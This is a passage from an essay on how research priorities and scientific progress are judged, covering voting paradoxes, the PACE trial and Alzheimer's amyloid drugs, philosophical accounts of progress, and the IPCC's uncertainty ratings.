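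Studies of other conditions have found similar gaps. In palliative care, a 2023 review found that the top priority, how to look after dying people outside working hours, ranked ninth out of eleven for direct funding. But spending is only a proxy for how much funders care about a problem, because laboratory work is expensive and some problems, such as poor hospital food, may need money for improvements more than they need research.

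### When majorities run in a circle

Even if everyone affected could vote, the public might have no consistent order of priorities. Condorcet, whose jury theorem shows when majorities are reliable, also discovered that majorities can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Suppose three groups of equal size rank three research problems as follows.

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
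|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | Kinder treatment | Earlier diagnosis | Support at home |
| Carers | Earlier diagnosis | Support at home | Kinder treatment |
| Clinicians | Support at home | Kinder treatment | Earlier diagnosis |

Patients and clinicians prefer kinder treatment to earlier diagnosis, so treatment beats diagnosis by two groups to one. Patients and carers prefer earlier diagnosis to support at home, so diagnosis beats support by the same margin. But carers and clinicians prefer support to treatment, so support beats treatment, even though the first two results suggest the opposite. Whichever problem a funder chooses, two of the three groups would prefer a different one.

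If the groups vote on two problems at a time, whoever sets the order of the votes decides the outcome. If they begin with treatment against diagnosis, treatment wins and then loses to support. If they begin with diagnosis against support, diagnosis wins and then loses to treatment. A chair who wants diagnosis to win can begin with support against treatment, since support wins that vote and then loses to diagnosis.

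Some partnerships use points, which cannot produce a circle. When people rank ten questions, their first choice gets ten points, their second nine, and so on. In the example, giving two points for a first choice and one for a second leaves all three problems tied on three points. Suppose the organisers then add a near-duplicate, "visits from a nurse", and every group ranks it just below support at home. With three points for a first choice, two for a second and one for a third, support gets 6 points, diagnosis 5, treatment 4 and nurse visits 3. Support now wins, although each group still ranks the original three problems in the same order. The people who merge 1,299 submissions into 108 questions can therefore affect the result even if they don't vote.

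In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that every method of combining people's rankings of three or more options has at least one of four flaws. It may rank the options in a circle, let the group's choice between two options depend on how people rank a third, override a unanimous preference, or let one person decide everything.

Circles cannot arise if people largely agree, or if they all see the options along a single line, as voters may when choosing a tax rate. Discussion can bring people's rankings closer together. In the children's cancer workshop, all three groups had the same five questions in the same order after the second round. Agreement would be harder to reach across a whole country, and voters would be comparing cancer with problems as different as flooding and crime.

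### People who are missing from the vote

A majority can also be consistent and neglect a small group every time. Participants in the children's cancer workshop decided to favour questions that would help the most children. They placed little weight on how to improve life with a Hickman line (a tube into a vein for giving drugs and taking blood) because not every child has one. Chronic fatigue reached the top ten because two participants knew it from experience.

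Organisers can protect a minority by counting its votes separately, but they have to identify it first. In a partnership on type 2 diabetes, patients and clinicians disagreed so much that the steering group refused to combine their rankings and took the top ten from each. It then checked the choices of Black, Asian and minority ethnic respondents, which added one question that was not on the other lists. The children's cancer team had less data for such checks, because men and boys were under-represented, most respondents were white, and no family doctor answered the first survey.

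Surveys of patients and families will probably give too little weight to slow research, because future patients cannot answer them. A child who gets cancer in 2045 may benefit most from a treatment that takes twenty years to develop, while better hospital food helps the children on the ward now. Some of the mismatch that Bish and colleagues found may therefore exist because funders, intentionally or not, supported work that will mainly help later patients. Kitcher could add representatives of future people to his ideal conversation, but they would have to guess what those people will need.

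People who are too young or too ill to take part also need someone else to speak for them, and even a well-placed spokesperson can misjudge their priorities. Parents made up more than half of the respondents in both adult surveys on children's cancer. Yet two of the children's top three priorities, a better time in hospital and treatment closer to home, did not reach the adults' shortlist.

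## What counts as a solution

Patients, clinicians and researchers can agree on which problem to tackle first and still disagree about whether anyone has solved it. Under the convergence standard, a problem is solved when competent people stop disputing the answer, whereas under the usefulness standard it is solved when the people who had it no longer suffer from it.

Either criterion can make a problem look solved before it is. For much of the twentieth century, doctors agreed that stress and excess acid caused stomach ulcers. From the late 1970s they had drugs that greatly reduced the acid, and patients' pain went away. The problem looked nearly solved by both criteria, but the ulcers often came back when patients stopped taking the drugs. In the early 1980s Robin Warren and Barry Marshall, two doctors in Perth, Australia, found a bacterium in the stomachs of ulcer patients. It turned out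 to cause most ulcers, and a short course of antibiotics could cure them.

Relief can also have nothing to do with the research. People tend to see a doctor when they feel worst, so many would feel better a year later whatever the doctor did.

### Boundary problems

Many philosophical problems consist of three claims that all look plausible but cannot all be true. Stoljar, in *Is there Progress in Philosophy?*, calls these boundary problems. The first claim sets a limit on what can be true, known or reasonably believed. The second is that a certain thing would go beyond that limit if it existed, and the third is that it does exist. Philosophers solve the problem by rejecting or changing one of the claims.

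One of his examples comes from Quine, who imagined a linguist studying an unknown language. Its speakers call out "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. The word could mean "rabbit", but it could also mean "attached part of a rabbit", since the speakers never see one without the other. Quine argued that the linguist could watch the speakers forever and still find rival translations that fitted everything they did. Dellsén and colleagues set out Stoljar's version of the problem roughly as follows:

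1. There are facts about meaning.
2. If there are facts about meaning, facts about behaviour determine all of them.
3. If there are facts about meaning, facts about behaviour do not determine all of them.

If the second and third claims are both true, there are no facts about meaning, which contradicts the first. Quine was willing to give up the first claim. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Willard van Orman Quine*, he thought the idea of meaning was too unclear to explain anything in science. Stoljar holds that philosophers have since agreed to reject the second claim, and that this solves the problem.

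This answers the question of whether behaviour fixes all the facts about meaning, but it doesn't explain what makes "gavagai" mean "rabbit". A follower of Quine could also object that philosophers disliked his conclusion and so rejected the claim that led to it.

Stoljar replies that the solution has to be negative, because nobody can resolve a conflict between three claims without giving something up. He adds that rejecting a limit also opens up possibilities, since philosophers can then look for facts about meaning beyond behaviour.

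Dellsén and colleagues suggest that both sides may be right, because progress comes in degrees. A solution that kept the second claim would have given philosophers the beginnings of a theory of meaning, so it would arguably have been greater progress than rejecting the claim. But negative answers can be very informative. If one of twelve guests stole a ring, you can identify the thief by ruling out the other eleven.

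Stoljar's treatment of David Hume's problem of induction is easier to challenge. Hume argued that it is never rational to infer that all emeralds are green from the fact that every emerald seen so far has been green. On Stoljar's reading, Hume assumed that an inference is rational only if the premise guarantees the conclusion. Almost all philosophers now reject that assumption, so Stoljar counts Hume's problem as solved. Yet many people care about the problem because they want to know when past experience is a good guide to the future. They need an account of which inferences are good and why, and rejecting Hume's assumption does not provide one.

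Philosophers can settle a dispute without answering the question behind it. Chapter 1 of Stoljar's 2017 book gives the example of Frank Jackson's 1982 argument from sensation against the view that all facts are physical. Some critics thought the argument contained a well-known logical error. Specialists now agree that it does not, but they still disagree about whether all facts are physical. Stoljar does not think such a case is enough to refute pessimists about philosophy.

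He accepts that philosophers want explanations as well as ways out of contradictions. Following David Lewis, he treats an explanation as information, which can be more or less accurate, specific and well supported. He thinks philosophers now have better information about consciousness than they used to, though they have no complete theory of it. On this view, an explanation can keep improving with no obvious end point.

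### Wicked problems

The Berkeley professors Horst Rittel, a design theorist, and Melvin Webber, a city planner, thought that public policy problems are never finally solved. In *Dilemmas in a general theory of planning* (1973), they called these problems "wicked" and contrasted them with "tame" ones, such as solving an equation. A mathematician who has solved an equation can check the answer and stop.

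A wicked problem has no agreed formulation. One person may describe poverty as a lack of income, another as a lack of skills, and a third as a result of poor health. Each description suggests a remedy, so people who disagree about the remedy usually disagree about what the problem is. Planners also never reach a point where the work is finished. They stop when they run out of time or money, or when they decide the result is good enough. They can't experiment freely either, because a city that builds a motorway through a neighbourhood can't put the neighbourhood back if the plan fails.

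Rittel and Webber concluded that social problems have no definitive and objective solutions, and that a society with many different values has no indisputable public good. If they are right, neither criterion for a solution will ever be fully met. Experts will keep disputing the answer because they start from different descriptions of the problem, and what relieves one group may burden another.

The main later criticism is that the line between wicked and tame problems is too sharp. Turnbull and Hoppe, in *Problematizing "Wickedness"* (2019), argue that Rittel and Webber wrongly assumed that scientific problems arrive already well defined. Scientists also have to decide what their problem is, as physicists' disagreement about the meaning of quantum mechanics shows. Alford and Head, in *Wicked and Less Wicked Problems* (2017), object that calling a problem wicked makes anything short of a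 complete solution look like failure. They would ask how complex a problem is and how far the people involved disagree about it.

This criticism seems right. Smoking has most of the features of a wicked problem, since people disagree about whether it is a matter of addiction, free choice or corporate behaviour, and no government has ended it. But the share of British adults who smoke fell from nearly half in the mid-1970s to about 12 percent in 2023, so far fewer people have the problem even though nobody has solved it. To measure such partial relief, researchers need a threshold for who has been helped, and people can disagree about that too.

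### The design of the PACE trial

The PACE trial was a British comparison of treatments for chronic fatigue syndrome, a disabling illness of unknown cause also known as myalgic encephalomyelitis, or ME. It causes severe fatigue, pain and poor concentration, and exertion makes the symptoms worse. There is no laboratory test for it, so doctors have to judge recovery from what patients report and what they can do.

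The investigators recruited 641 adults from six clinics in England and Scotland and randomly assigned them to four groups. Everyone could see a specialist doctor, and three groups were also offered up to 15 sessions with a therapist. The 2007 *Protocol for the PACE trial* describes each therapy as based on a different idea of the illness.

| Treatment | Idea of the illness | What patients did |
|---|---|---|
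| Specialist medical care alone | None in particular | Received general advice and medicines for symptoms such as pain |
| Adaptive pacing | An unidentified physical disease | Kept their activity within the energy they had |
| Cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) | Fear of activity keeps patients ill | Questioned unhelpful beliefs and gradually returned to normal activity |
| Graded exercise | Patients are out of condition and have become intolerant of exercise | Built up exercise from a level they could manage |

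In Rittel and Webber's terms, the problem had no agreed formulation. An exercise programme could be dangerous if the illness is an unidentified disease that exertion makes worse, but resting could keep patients ill if they are mainly out of condition.

The main results, published in 2011, favoured CBT and graded exercise. A year after joining the trial, patients in these two groups reported less fatigue and better physical function than patients in the other two. Most of the later argument has been about how many of them had improved or recovered.

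### Two definitions of recovery

The PACE trial's protocol had a strict definition of recovery, based mainly on questionnaires. *Recovery from chronic fatigue syndrome after treatments given in the PACE trial* (White, Goldsmith et al., 2013) used a looser one.

| Measure | Planned in 2007 | Published in 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Fatigue | No more than 3 of 11 items worse than usual | 18 or less on a scale from 0 to 33 |
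| Physical function, from 0 to 100 | 85 or more | 60 or more |
| Change in overall health | "Very much better" | "Much better" or "very much better" |
| Diagnosis | No longer meets any of three definitions of the illness | No longer meets the definition used to recruit patients |

To join the trial, patients had to score 65 or less for physical function. Someone could therefore enter with a score of 65, fall to 60 and still pass this part of the recovery test. They would also have needed to report less fatigue and much better health to count as recovered.

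The investigators also replaced their definition of improvement. The original definition required a physical function score of at least 75 or a 50 percent increase, along with a similarly large fall in fatigue. The published one required a gain of 8 points in physical function and a drop of 2 points in fatigue. After a Freedom of Information request led to the release of some of the trial's data, Wilshire, Kindlon and colleagues (2018) calculated the results under the original definitions in *Rethinking the treatment of chronic fatigue syndrome*.

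| Result after a year | CBT | Graded exercise | Medical care alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improved, planned definition | 20% | 21% | 10% |
| Improved, published definition | 59% | 61% | 45% |
| Recovered, planned definition | 7% | 4% | 3% |
| Recovered, published definition | 22% | 22% | 7% |

The change greatly increased improvement rates in every group, but the advantage of the two therapies rose only from about 10 percentage points to about 15. It affected their advantage in recovery much more. By the published definition, doctors would have to treat seven patients with either therapy for one extra patient to recover. By the planned definition, they would have to treat about 25 with CBT or 100 with graded exercise, and even these small advantages could be due to chance.

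White and colleagues derived the new physical function threshold from a survey of English adults, whose average score was 84 with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 24. Subtracting the standard deviation from the average gives 60, which they took as the bottom of the normal range. They thought the original threshold of 85 was too high because about half of the general working-age population would fall below it.

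Wilshire and colleagues object that the survey included very old and chronically ill people. Most healthy people score close to 100, and a minority with very low scores pulls the average down and increases the spread. Among working-age people with no long-term illness or disability, even someone in the bottom tenth could score 85. A score of 60 is close to the average for patients with mild heart failure. Much of this dispute is about whether recovery means becoming like the average adult, when that average includes people who are ill, or like a healthy adult. Patients who hear that they can recover will probably expect to become healthy.

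In their reply, *The PACE trial of treatments for chronic fatigue syndrome*, the investigators Sharpe, Goldsmith and Chalder (2019) point out that there is no generally accepted definition of recovery, and that CBT and graded exercise did best under every definition they tried. They prefer their published definition because its recovery rates fit earlier studies and their own clinical experience. That reason is weak, because if researchers choose a threshold that produces the rate they expected, the result can't show that their expectation was right.

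The two sides also disagree about what a protocol is for. Wilshire and Kindlon (2019) write in *Response* that the investigators treat the protocol as a preliminary plan they can improve, while the critics treat it as a contract. Sharpe and colleagues say they changed the scoring of the main outcomes on statistical advice, before analysing the data and with the approval of the trial's oversight committees. Wilshire and colleagues found no published evidence that the steering committee had approved the new definition of recovery, and date that change to more than a year after the trial ended. The investigators could have avoided much of the argument by publishing the results under both definitions.

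### Whether patients really improved

Even under the planned definition, about twice as many patients improved with CBT or graded exercise as with medical care alone. Whether these differences are statistically significant depends on how many comparisons the analysis corrects for. If the therapies made no difference, the probability of a gap at least this large would be 1.5 percent for CBT and 1 percent for graded exercise. Researchers usually call a result significant if this probability is below 5 percent, but each extra comparison makes a false positive more likely, so they often divide the 5 percent by the number of comparisons.

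Wilshire and colleagues divided the 5 percent significance threshold by six, the number of comparisons in the protocol. Neither therapy met the resulting threshold of 0.8 percent. With the five comparisons in a later statistical plan, the threshold is 1 percent, and graded exercise just reaches it. Sharpe and colleagues think the right number is two, which gives a threshold of 2.5 percent that both therapies meet. Missing the stricter threshold does not prove that the therapies do nothing.

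A more serious reason for doubt is that patients knew which treatment they were getting and rated their own fatigue. The therapy manuals also encouraged optimism. Patients in the CBT group read that CBT was "a powerful and safe treatment". Sharpe and colleagues answer that patients began with at least as much confidence in pacing as in CBT, yet pacing did worse. This is good evidence against a simple effect of hope or attention. But CBT was partly meant to make patients focus less on their symptoms, which could change their answers to a fatigue questionnaire even if they were no less ill.

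Measurements that did not depend on patients' ratings could have helped. After a year, the graded exercise group walked about 30 metres farther in six minutes than the group with medical care alone, though nearly a third of the exercise group did not complete the test. Wilshire and colleagues found no significant differences in fitness, days lost from work or the share of patients on disability benefits. In 2013 White and colleagues had defended leaving such measures out of their definition of recovery, arguing that employment also depends on the job market and that objective measures of activity do not match patients' own reports well. Both points are fair, but if we accept them, there is little evidence besides those reports that the therapies worked.

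The groups no longer differed two and a half years after the start. Sharpe and colleagues explain that many patients in the other groups had received CBT or graded exercise after the trial ended, so comparing the original groups was misleading. Wilshire and colleagues looked only at patients who had received no further therapy and still found no difference. Neither analysis can settle the matter, because after the first year patients and doctors chose the treatments instead of having them assigned at random.

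### The patients and the 2021 guideline

Many patients rejected the theory behind the therapies as well as the results. They argued that CBT and graded exercise relied on a flawed model of what causes the illness, according to *Non Pharmacological interventions for people with ME/CFS* (2021) by the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises England's health service on treatment. Patients also reported in surveys that exercise programmes had made them worse. Sharpe and colleagues suggest that the people who answer such surveys may differ from those in the trial, or that their therapists may have increased their activity too quickly. They add that a therapy can help without revealing the cause of an illness, since similar therapies reduce fatigue in multiple sclerosis.

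NICE had recommended both therapies in 2007. In response to its draft of new advice, 74 organisations sent in 4,037 comments. According to NICE (2021), patient groups broadly welcomed the statement that doctors should not offer graded exercise, while several professional groups said it helped some people. The final guideline, published in October 2021, advises against any programme with fixed increases in activity and any based on the theory that patients are out of condition. Patients may still choose a personal exercise programme under a physiotherapist who specialises in the illness. Doctors may offer CBT to help patients manage symptoms and distress, but not as a cure.

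NICE's *Rationale and impact* shows how much the committee relied on patients' accounts. Its members considered the trials alongside their own experience and interviews in which patients described harm. They acknowledged that the results of exercise had varied.

Four committee members resigned in protest, and seven medical bodies signed a joint statement of concern. *Anomalies in the review process and interpretation of the evidence*, whose authors include the PACE trial's principal investigators, calls the new advice a U-turn. *Impact of the COVID-19 Pandemic and the 2021 National Institute for Health* (2025) lists the main objections. One is that NICE gave more weight to patients' reports of harm than to randomised trials that had found none. Another is that NICE downgraded trials for not requiring patients to have post-exertional malaise (a worsening of symptoms after effort), although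 the therapies had worked about equally well under different definitions of the illness.

Defenders of the guideline dispute that last point. According to *The PACE Trial's GET Manual for Therapists Exposes the Fixed Incremental Nature* (2025), the trial's protocol described post-exertional malaise as feeling ill after exertion. The usual definition requires a loss of function after trivial effort, often hours or days later, with an abnormally slow recovery. If the paper is right, some patients in the trial may not have had the illness the guideline covers.

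People disagree even about what the exercise therapy was. In The Independent's *Graded exercise therapy 'should no longer be recommended for people with ME'*, the consultant physician Alastair Miller says NICE misrepresented it as a series of fixed increases, and that most clinics fitted it to each patient. The protocol describes patients and therapists planning each fortnight's exercise together, but also sets target heart rates and times.

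The field has met neither criterion for a solution. Competent people still dispute the answer, and even by the looser definition of recovery, 78 percent of patients who received CBT or graded exercise did not recover. The guideline protects patients from being pushed into exercise that harms them, but it also withdraws a therapy that may have helped some of them a little. The evidence for a modest benefit was too weak to justify telling patients that the therapies would make them well.

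### Drugs that clear amyloid

In Alzheimer's disease, clumps of a protein called amyloid build up in patients' brains years before they lose their memory. Many researchers think this build-up starts the disease, so a drug that removes amyloid might slow it. In a drug trial, the amount of amyloid seen on a brain scan is a surrogate outcome, which is a proxy for what patients care about, such as remembering and looking after themselves.

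The US Food and Drug Administration approved the drug aducanumab in June 2021 because it cleared amyloid, which officials thought was reasonably likely to predict a benefit. The manufacturer, Biogen, had stopped two large trials early because the drug seemed likely to fail. In the completed analysis, patients on the high dose declined 22 percent more slowly than those on placebo in one trial, but no more slowly in the other. Before the approval, ten of the agency's eleven outside advisers voted against treating the successful trial as the main evidence that the drug worked, and the eleventh was uncertain. Three advisers resigned after it, and Biogen announced in 2024 that it was abandoning the drug.

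Two later drugs had clearer results. *Lecanemab in Early Alzheimer's Disease* (van Dyck et al., 2023) reported a trial of 1,795 people with early symptoms, and *Donanemab in Early Symptomatic Alzheimer Disease* (Sims et al., 2023) reported one of 1,736. Both teams measured amyloid in centiloids, a scale on which healthy young adults average about 0 and typical Alzheimer's patients about 100. They also rated how well patients think and manage daily life on an 18-point scale, where a higher score is worse.

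| Drug | Length of trial | Fall in amyloid with the drug | Decline with the drug | Decline with placebo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lecanemab | 18 months | 55 centiloids | 1.21 points | 1.66 points |
| Donanemab | 76 weeks | 87 centiloids | 1.72 points | 2.42 points |

Lecanemab brought average amyloid below the level that doctors commonly treat as abnormal, but patients still got worse, and their decline was only 27 percent slower than on placebo. The difference of 0.45 points is slightly smaller than the smallest change the scale can record in one person. It equals about five months of decline on placebo (0.45 ÷ 1.66 × 18 months). The same calculation for donanemab also gives about five months.

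The treatment also has drawbacks for patients, who need regular infusions and repeated brain scans to check for swelling or bleeding that the drugs can cause. Scans showed swelling in about 13 percent of patients on lecanemab and 24 percent of those on donanemab, compared with about 2 percent on placebo. Most patients with swelling had no symptoms, but a few patients have died.

Critics think the benefit is too small to notice. In earlier research, when clinicians judged that a patient had become meaningfully worse, the patient's score had usually changed by one or two points on the 18-point scale. Ebell and colleagues (2024) combined trials of eight amyloid drugs, involving more than 23,000 participants, and found that none of the drugs had an average benefit that large.

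Defenders reply that this threshold describes a change in one patient, while the trials measure an average difference between groups. Suppose lecanemab completely stopped the disease in 27 percent of patients and did nothing for the rest. The average difference would still be 0.45 points, but those 27 percent would have benefited greatly. The trials do not show that this happened, and doctors cannot yet tell in advance who will benefit most.

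Defenders also expect the benefit to grow with time. Eisai, which developed lecanemab, reported in 2024 that patients who had taken it for three years had declined 0.95 points less than similar people in a separate study of untreated patients. That is about twice the difference at 18 months. But the comparison wasn't randomized, and patients who keep coming for infusions for three years may be healthier or better supported than those who don't.

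Regulators in the United States, the European Union and Britain have approved both drugs for some patients. But in draft guidance in June 2025, NICE advised the health service not to pay for either, because it judged a delay of four to six months too small a benefit for the cost. The regulators had asked whether the benefits outweighed the risks for patients taking the drugs, while NICE also had to consider what the money could do for other patients.

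## Standards that combine expert agreement with public use

The trials of lecanemab and donanemab helped doctors and health services only because researchers published the results. If the companies had kept the results secret, they would have learned just as much about Alzheimer's disease, but nobody else could have used the findings to decide whether the drugs were worth taking or paying for.

In *By-Whom or For-Whom?*, Dellsén bases a definition of progress on this difference. Philosophers have usually judged progress by changes in what scientists believe, know or understand. He calls this the by-whom conception because it concerns the people who make the progress. On his for-whom conception, progress depends on what research enables its users to know or understand. The main users are often other scientists, but doctors, engineers, teachers and policy makers use research too.

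The convergence standard is a by-whom standard because it depends entirely on what experts think. Dellsén moves partway toward the usefulness standard by looking beyond experts, but the benefit he looks for is better understanding, which may not lead to better health or cleaner water.

### Dr N.'s forgotten paper

One of Dellsén's objections to the by-whom conception uses a story by Alexander Bird. A scientist, Dr N., makes a discovery in an unfashionable field and publishes it after normal peer review. A few years later, Dr N. has died, and the editor, the referees and the paper's few readers have died or forgotten it. Bird thinks science made progress when the paper came out and has not lost it since. But if progress depends on what individual scientists know, that progress was lost once everyone who knew of the discovery had died or forgotten it.

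Bird's solution is that a scientific community can know something as a group even if no living member does. Dellsén replies that what a community knows can differ from what it publishes. If all the researchers who study a disease discovered a cure, realised that it would end their careers, and agreed not to publish it, they would still know about it as a group. In a variation on Bird's story, every other scientist dies when Dr N. does, but the paper survives in libraries. No scientific community is left to know anything, yet any member of the public can still look up the discovery. Dellsén concludes that Dr N. made progress by publishing, whatever the community knew.

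Dellsén gives little weight to intuitions about invented cases, but Gregor Mendel's work is a similar case that really happened. Mendel published his experiments on inheritance in peas in 1866, and biologists largely ignored them until 1900. By the convergence standard, the progress came when biologists accepted his results, whereas on Dellsén's view it came in 1866, 34 years before biologists benefited from it.

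Dellsén also objects that the by-whom conception makes progress depend on who counts as a scientist. Suppose a field progresses when a majority of its members accept a correct theory, and 50 out of 100 accept it. If we also count a convinced doctoral student as a member, the theory has 51 supporters out of 101 and the field has progressed, but if we count a sceptical lab assistant instead, it has not. Dellsén argues that where this border falls should not matter at all, even though every group has unclear borders. His own account also needs a border, around the society that research serves, and he leaves open whether that society is one country or all of humanity. He finds this less troubling because whom research should serve is an ethical question anyway.

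The objection Dellsén considers most fundamental is about why the public should pay for research. If progress only improved scientists' minds, scientists would have a reason to value it, as people value their own education, but taxpayers would not. Dellsén argues that pointing to the practical benefits of scientists' knowledge doesn't fully answer this objection, because some research has few such benefits. The Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, cost about $4.75 billion, and hardly anyone expected its practical uses to justify the price. Even when research is useful, people outside the field benefit only after someone tells them about it. For example, discovering that some people have a genetic risk of a disease doesn't help patients until doctors hear of it.

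A defender of the by-whom conception could accept all this and say that the discovery was the progress, and that telling doctors only spread its benefits. In *The Noetic Approach*, Dellsén also objects that an account of progress should not encourage scientists to keep results secret, as private companies often do.

### Published results that nobody can use

According to Dellsén (2021), in *Understanding scientific progress*, research makes progress on a topic when it changes the publicly available information in a way that enables people to understand the topic better. Someone understands a topic to the extent that they have an accurate and comprehensive model of what it depends on. For example, the time a pendulum takes to swing back and forth is approximately

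*T* = 2π√(*L*/*g*)

where *L* is its length and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. A pendulum one metre long takes about two seconds, and one four times as long takes twice the time. Someone who grasps the formula also knows that the weight of the pendulum makes no difference, which is part of understanding it.

Dellsén does not count every published truth as progress. Between 2000 and 2009, the divorce rate in Maine closely followed the amount of margarine that Americans ate. The correlation is real but seems to be a coincidence, so nobody can learn from it what either figure depends on. However, Dellsén does not require experts to be justified in believing a theory. Three earlier theories of heredity had failed when Walter Sutton published his theory in the early 1900s that chromosomes carry inherited traits, but Dellsén counts its publication as progress. Evidence still matters on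 his account, because without it people could not tell which theories were accurate and would rarely use the accurate ones.

A published result can be useless because researchers collected accurate data so unsystematically that nobody can conclude anything from them. Dellsén does not count this as progress, since nobody can understand more as a result. A result can also be useless because people understand it but cannot act on it, as with an explanation of how a distant star exploded. Dellsén counts this as progress, though it fails the usefulness standard unless it satisfies the public's curiosity.

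The hardest case for Dellsén's account is a result that the people who need it cannot get. Suppose a chemist discovers why a town's water is making people ill and publishes the explanation in a journal that nobody in the town can afford. Dellsén treats information as public even if it is expensive or difficult to get and nobody ever reads it. On this view, the chemist has made progress, although the town is no healthier or better informed. Dellsén could say that a free article would have been greater progress because more people could have understood the problem. This seems right, but the amount of progress would then depend on journal prices and on how well readers can follow technical writing.

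### The ability to predict and intervene

Douglas, in *Pure Science and the Problem of Progress* (2014), starts from Kuhn's difficulty in measuring progress when a new research tradition drops some of its predecessor's problems. For instance, after Antoine Lavoisier transformed chemistry, chemists stopped asking why metals are shiny and easy to shape. Douglas thinks the difficulty arises because philosophers judge science by its theories. The idea that "pure" science is separate from and superior to its applications became popular in the 1870s and 1880s, when professors were asking for money for laboratories. She argues that the distinction between pure and applied science is unsound.

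Without it, she can define scientific progress as a growing capacity to predict, control, manipulate and intervene. Scientists may abandon a theory, but she thinks they almost never lose an ability the theory gave them. The only possible exception she can think of is astrological prediction, which hardly counts as an ability. Scurvy prevention is a better counterexample. The British navy largely eliminated scurvy with lemon juice after 1795, then switched to limes, which contain much less vitamin C. Doctors later blamed tainted food, and polar explorers were again getting scurvy in the early 1900s.

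Her definition covers more than technology because it counts prediction. Astronomers make progress when they predict an eclipse more accurately, even though they cannot change it. The ability a method gives people counts as progress even when experts disagree about why the method works, as physicists do about quantum mechanics. Expert agreement on a theory does not count as progress if the theory improves nobody's predictions or control.

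Douglas accepts that under this definition, a germ designed to kill one ethnic group or a better way of controlling people's thoughts would count as scientific progress. She therefore thinks neither scientists nor the public should be satisfied with it. She thinks knowledge is normally good, but that people must also judge whether a particular capacity is likely to serve humane ends. Her position is close to the usefulness standard and has the same difficulty when people disagree about which ends are good.

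### Findings that people know in common

Jacob Stegenga gives expert agreement a larger role. In *Justifying Scientific Progress* (2023), he argues that science progresses when the justification for a claim changes, whether it gets stronger or weaker. In 1998, psychologists published evidence that self-control is a resource that people can use up. Larger experiments later did not find the effect, and Stegenga counts this as progress because it weakened the justification for the claim. He does not require a well-supported claim to be true, but he does require the scientific community to take up the finding. Dr N.'s paper would therefore not be enough for progress if the community had never taken it up.

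Stegenga (2026), in *Heart of Science*, says science aims for common knowledge, which he describes as a broadly shared and mutually justified finding. People must share the reasons for a finding as well as the conclusion, so researchers who merely copy a colleague's view fall short of this aim. He also thinks we should judge scientists by how well they justify their claims, because people may not be able to tell in the short term whether a claim is true. Researchers who argued carefully for a theory that later proved false may still have done good science.

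Experts can have common knowledge of one part of a subject and not another. Psychiatrists widely agree that lithium helps many people with bipolar disorder, and can point to trials that show it, but they have no agreed explanation of how it works. They could have common knowledge of the benefit but not of the cause. Separating the two is a sensible way to handle a useful treatment that experts disagree about. It doesn't help with knowledge that experts share but the public has no use for. Such knowledge could meet Stegenga's aim completely.

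Choi doubts that any form of knowledge can be the aim of all science, since clinical researchers want effective treatments and military researchers want weapons. Companies also have a reason to keep some of their findings from becoming common knowledge, because competitors could use them.

### Several kinds of progress

Pluralists think there are several kinds of progress and that no single kind is the real one. Choi's view is similar, since he counts achieving many different good aims as progress, and Kitcher's pragmatic progress is also close to pluralism. A pluralist can accept both that philosophers have made little progress toward agreement and that they have made a good deal in helping people think about their lives.

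Dellsén resists pluralism by distinguishing what promotes progress from what constitutes it. Medical researchers run randomised trials and economists build computer simulations, but both methods may lead to the same kind of understanding. He considers a mixed definition, on which progress means either enabling people to understand more or getting theories closer to the truth. He would adopt such a definition only if his simpler account could not answer the objections raised against it.

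The accounts give different verdicts when experts agree on something useless, or when people benefit from something experts cannot explain.

| Account | Experts agree on an answer that has no practical use | A treatment works but experts disagree about why |
|---|---|---|
| Dellsén | Progress if the published answer enables people to understand more | Progress on what the treatment does, though not yet on why |
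| Douglas | Progress only if someone can predict or control more | Progress, subject to a judgement about whether the ability is good |
| Stegenga | Can be common knowledge if people share the reasons for it | Can be common knowledge that it works, but not why |
| Pluralism | Progress in agreement but not in practical benefit | Progress in practical benefit but not in agreement |

Pluralism describes these cases well, but a funder with one grant still has to choose between them. Dellsén has the same difficulty when he compares topics. He thinks progress on COVID-19 matters more than progress on misophonia, an extreme sensitivity to sounds such as chewing, but he sets aside the question of how much more. Pluralism also makes it easier for a field's members to excuse a poor record, because they can usually find some kind of progress they have made. They can prevent such excuses by saying in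 advance which kind of progress a project is meant to achieve.

According to Dellsén's *Normative, but Aimless*, Darrell Rowbottom goes further and denies that there are any objective standards of scientific progress, so people who say that a field has progressed are expressing their preferences. Dellsén replies that the same would then be true of every judgement about what is good or worth doing. This may not worry someone who already thinks so, but it means that the problem is not specific to contested fields.

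### How the IPCC rates its findings

A minister who has to decide how high to build a sea wall could in principle read the published research on sea level, but there is far too much of it. The 2021 report on the physical science by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) cites more than 14,000 papers. Two United Nations agencies set up the panel in 1988 to assess such research for governments, and it does no research of its own. The panel's existence suggests that Dellsén asks too little when he requires only that information be accessible in principle. He could answer that the panel also creates new public information by showing how thousands of separate findings fit together.

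The *Guidance Note for Lead Authors* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) explains how the panel's authors should describe uncertainty. For each important finding, a team rates the evidence as limited, medium or robust, based on its type, amount, quality and consistency. The team also rates agreement across the body of research as low, medium or high, without polling scientists. It then uses both ratings to choose one of five levels of confidence, from very low to very high. There is no formula for this step, so two teams with the same ratings could choose different levels, though stronger evidence and wider agreement should generally lead to greater confidence.

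Authors also state a probability when they have enough evidence. "Likely" means at least 66 percent, "very likely" at least 90 percent and "virtually certain" at least 99 percent. In 2021, for example, they concluded with high confidence that doubling atmospheric carbon dioxide would likely warm the planet by 2.5 to 4 degrees Celsius in the long run, compared with the 1.5 to 4.5 degrees they gave in 2013. They could narrow the range because studies of recent warming, ancient climates and physical processes such as cloud formation pointed to similar values.

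The guidance addresses some of the problems that make agreement misleading. Evidence is generally most robust when several independent lines of it support the same conclusion, and the jury theorem also requires voters to be independent. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that a group can settle on a view and become too confident in it, so they suggest that each author write down a judgement before the team discusses it.

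Experts and governments comment on the drafts, and the authors prepare a short summary for policy makers. Delegates from the panel's member governments (195 in 2021) then go through the summary line by line, with authors present, and try to reach consensus on every sentence. The authors check that each change is consistent with the full report, which governments accept without editing line by line. International reports on AI safety have not gone through this kind of approval.

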